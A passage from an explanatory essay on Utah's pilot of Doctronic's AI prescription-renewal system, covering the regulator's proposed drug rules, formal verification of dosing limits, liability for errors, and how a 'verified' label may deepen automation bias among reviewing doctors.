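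Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But they judged each prescription renewal from information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, both doctors could agree with it and be wrong. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone don't show that a system is safe to use independently.

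Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and other drugs, and complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges that there was no robust evidence of benefit either. The pilot was still in its first phase in the summer. Even so, Utah has expanded its programme, which by October also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

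### Rules that the regulator had to rewrite

Doctronic's system relies partly on a record of which prescriptions a patient has collected. Such a record may still show a prescription as active after a hospital doctor has stopped the drug. The AI could then follow every rule and renew a drug the patient should no longer take, much as the benefits software applied the right rule to the wrong income.

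In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to full medical records but decided against it because many patients would lose access to the service. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a doctor online for free, and note why any patients decline.

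One of its arguments was that the list of permitted drugs already left out those for which recent test results matter most. Yet the same memo proposes new rules for drugs still on the list, some of which depend on such results:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.
- Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI should ask about bleeding, new drugs and planned procedures, and pass the case to a doctor if any answer is yes.
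- Patients on these blood thinners should get a 30-day supply first and see a doctor at about day 90.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, which increases urine production, should have a blood test on file "within 30 days of the first refill".

Rules like these are good candidates for formal checking. Suppose a patient gets an initial 30-day supply of a blood thinner and then a 90-day renewal. The doctor's visit is due by day 90, but the supply lasts until day 120, so a system that checks for the visit only at the next renewal could check a month late. A solver would find this case at once if someone wrote the day-90 requirement as a property. The Office could then limit that renewal to 60 days or have the software check on day 90.

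The chlorthalidone rule needs clarification before anyone can encode it. The rule could mean that the blood test is due in the 30 days before the first refill or in the 30 days after it. Someone with medical authority has to choose, because under the second reading a patient could receive the refill before anyone had checked their potassium.

### Who signs the specification

The Utah memo also addresses liability for mistakes. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the limit for harm from renewal decisions, because the company was in practice exercising clinical judgement.

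A formal specification raises the same issue. If an engineer writes a 300 mg limit into a rule and a solver proves that the software stays within it, the engineer has still made a medical decision. A pharmacist or doctor should therefore sign off on the limit and its exceptions, and an engineer should sign off on the translation into logic. Both should work through concrete cases, because people can approve a formula without noticing a mistake in it, as some of the law students did with the Catala tax code.

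The signatures also need an expiry date. If a new guideline lowers the limit to 250 mg, the solver will keep proving that no patient gets more than 300 mg. The FDA recommends that decision support software identify its sources, such as by giving a guideline's date or version. A hospital could use that to withdraw a rule automatically when its source changes, but it would still need a named person to approve the replacement. In Utah, members of the pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns about particular drugs only after the pilot had begun, so that person also needs the power to change rules in a system already in use.

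### The effect of a "verified" label

People tend to rely too much on automated advice, which is called automation bias. The FDA warns that they may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to help the systems' human overseers stay aware of this risk.

The effect can be large even among specialists. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. The suggestions weren't labeled "verified", so we can't tell from the experiment how much difference that would make. But a label that suggests mathematical certainty could plausibly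 make doctors trust the suggestions more.

That could cancel out the benefit of the proof. Suppose an assistant makes ten dangerous suggestions in every 10,000, and doctors catch eight of them, so two reach patients. A proved rule layer then blocks five of the ten. If doctors see the word "verified" and catch only two of the remaining five, three reach patients, one more than before, even though the proof is correct and the software is better.

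Losing human review in the later phases of a pilot like Utah's could have a similar effect. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned the state that doctors would check occasionally instead of continuously. A regulator can measure the problem by inserting known errors into the cases under review and counting how many doctors catch with and without the label.

A more specific label might also help. For the imaginary drug, the screen could show "Dose within hospital limit for recorded weight and kidney function" along with both values. A doctor who sees a weight of 176 kg for an 80 kg patient might realize that someone had entered the weight in pounds.
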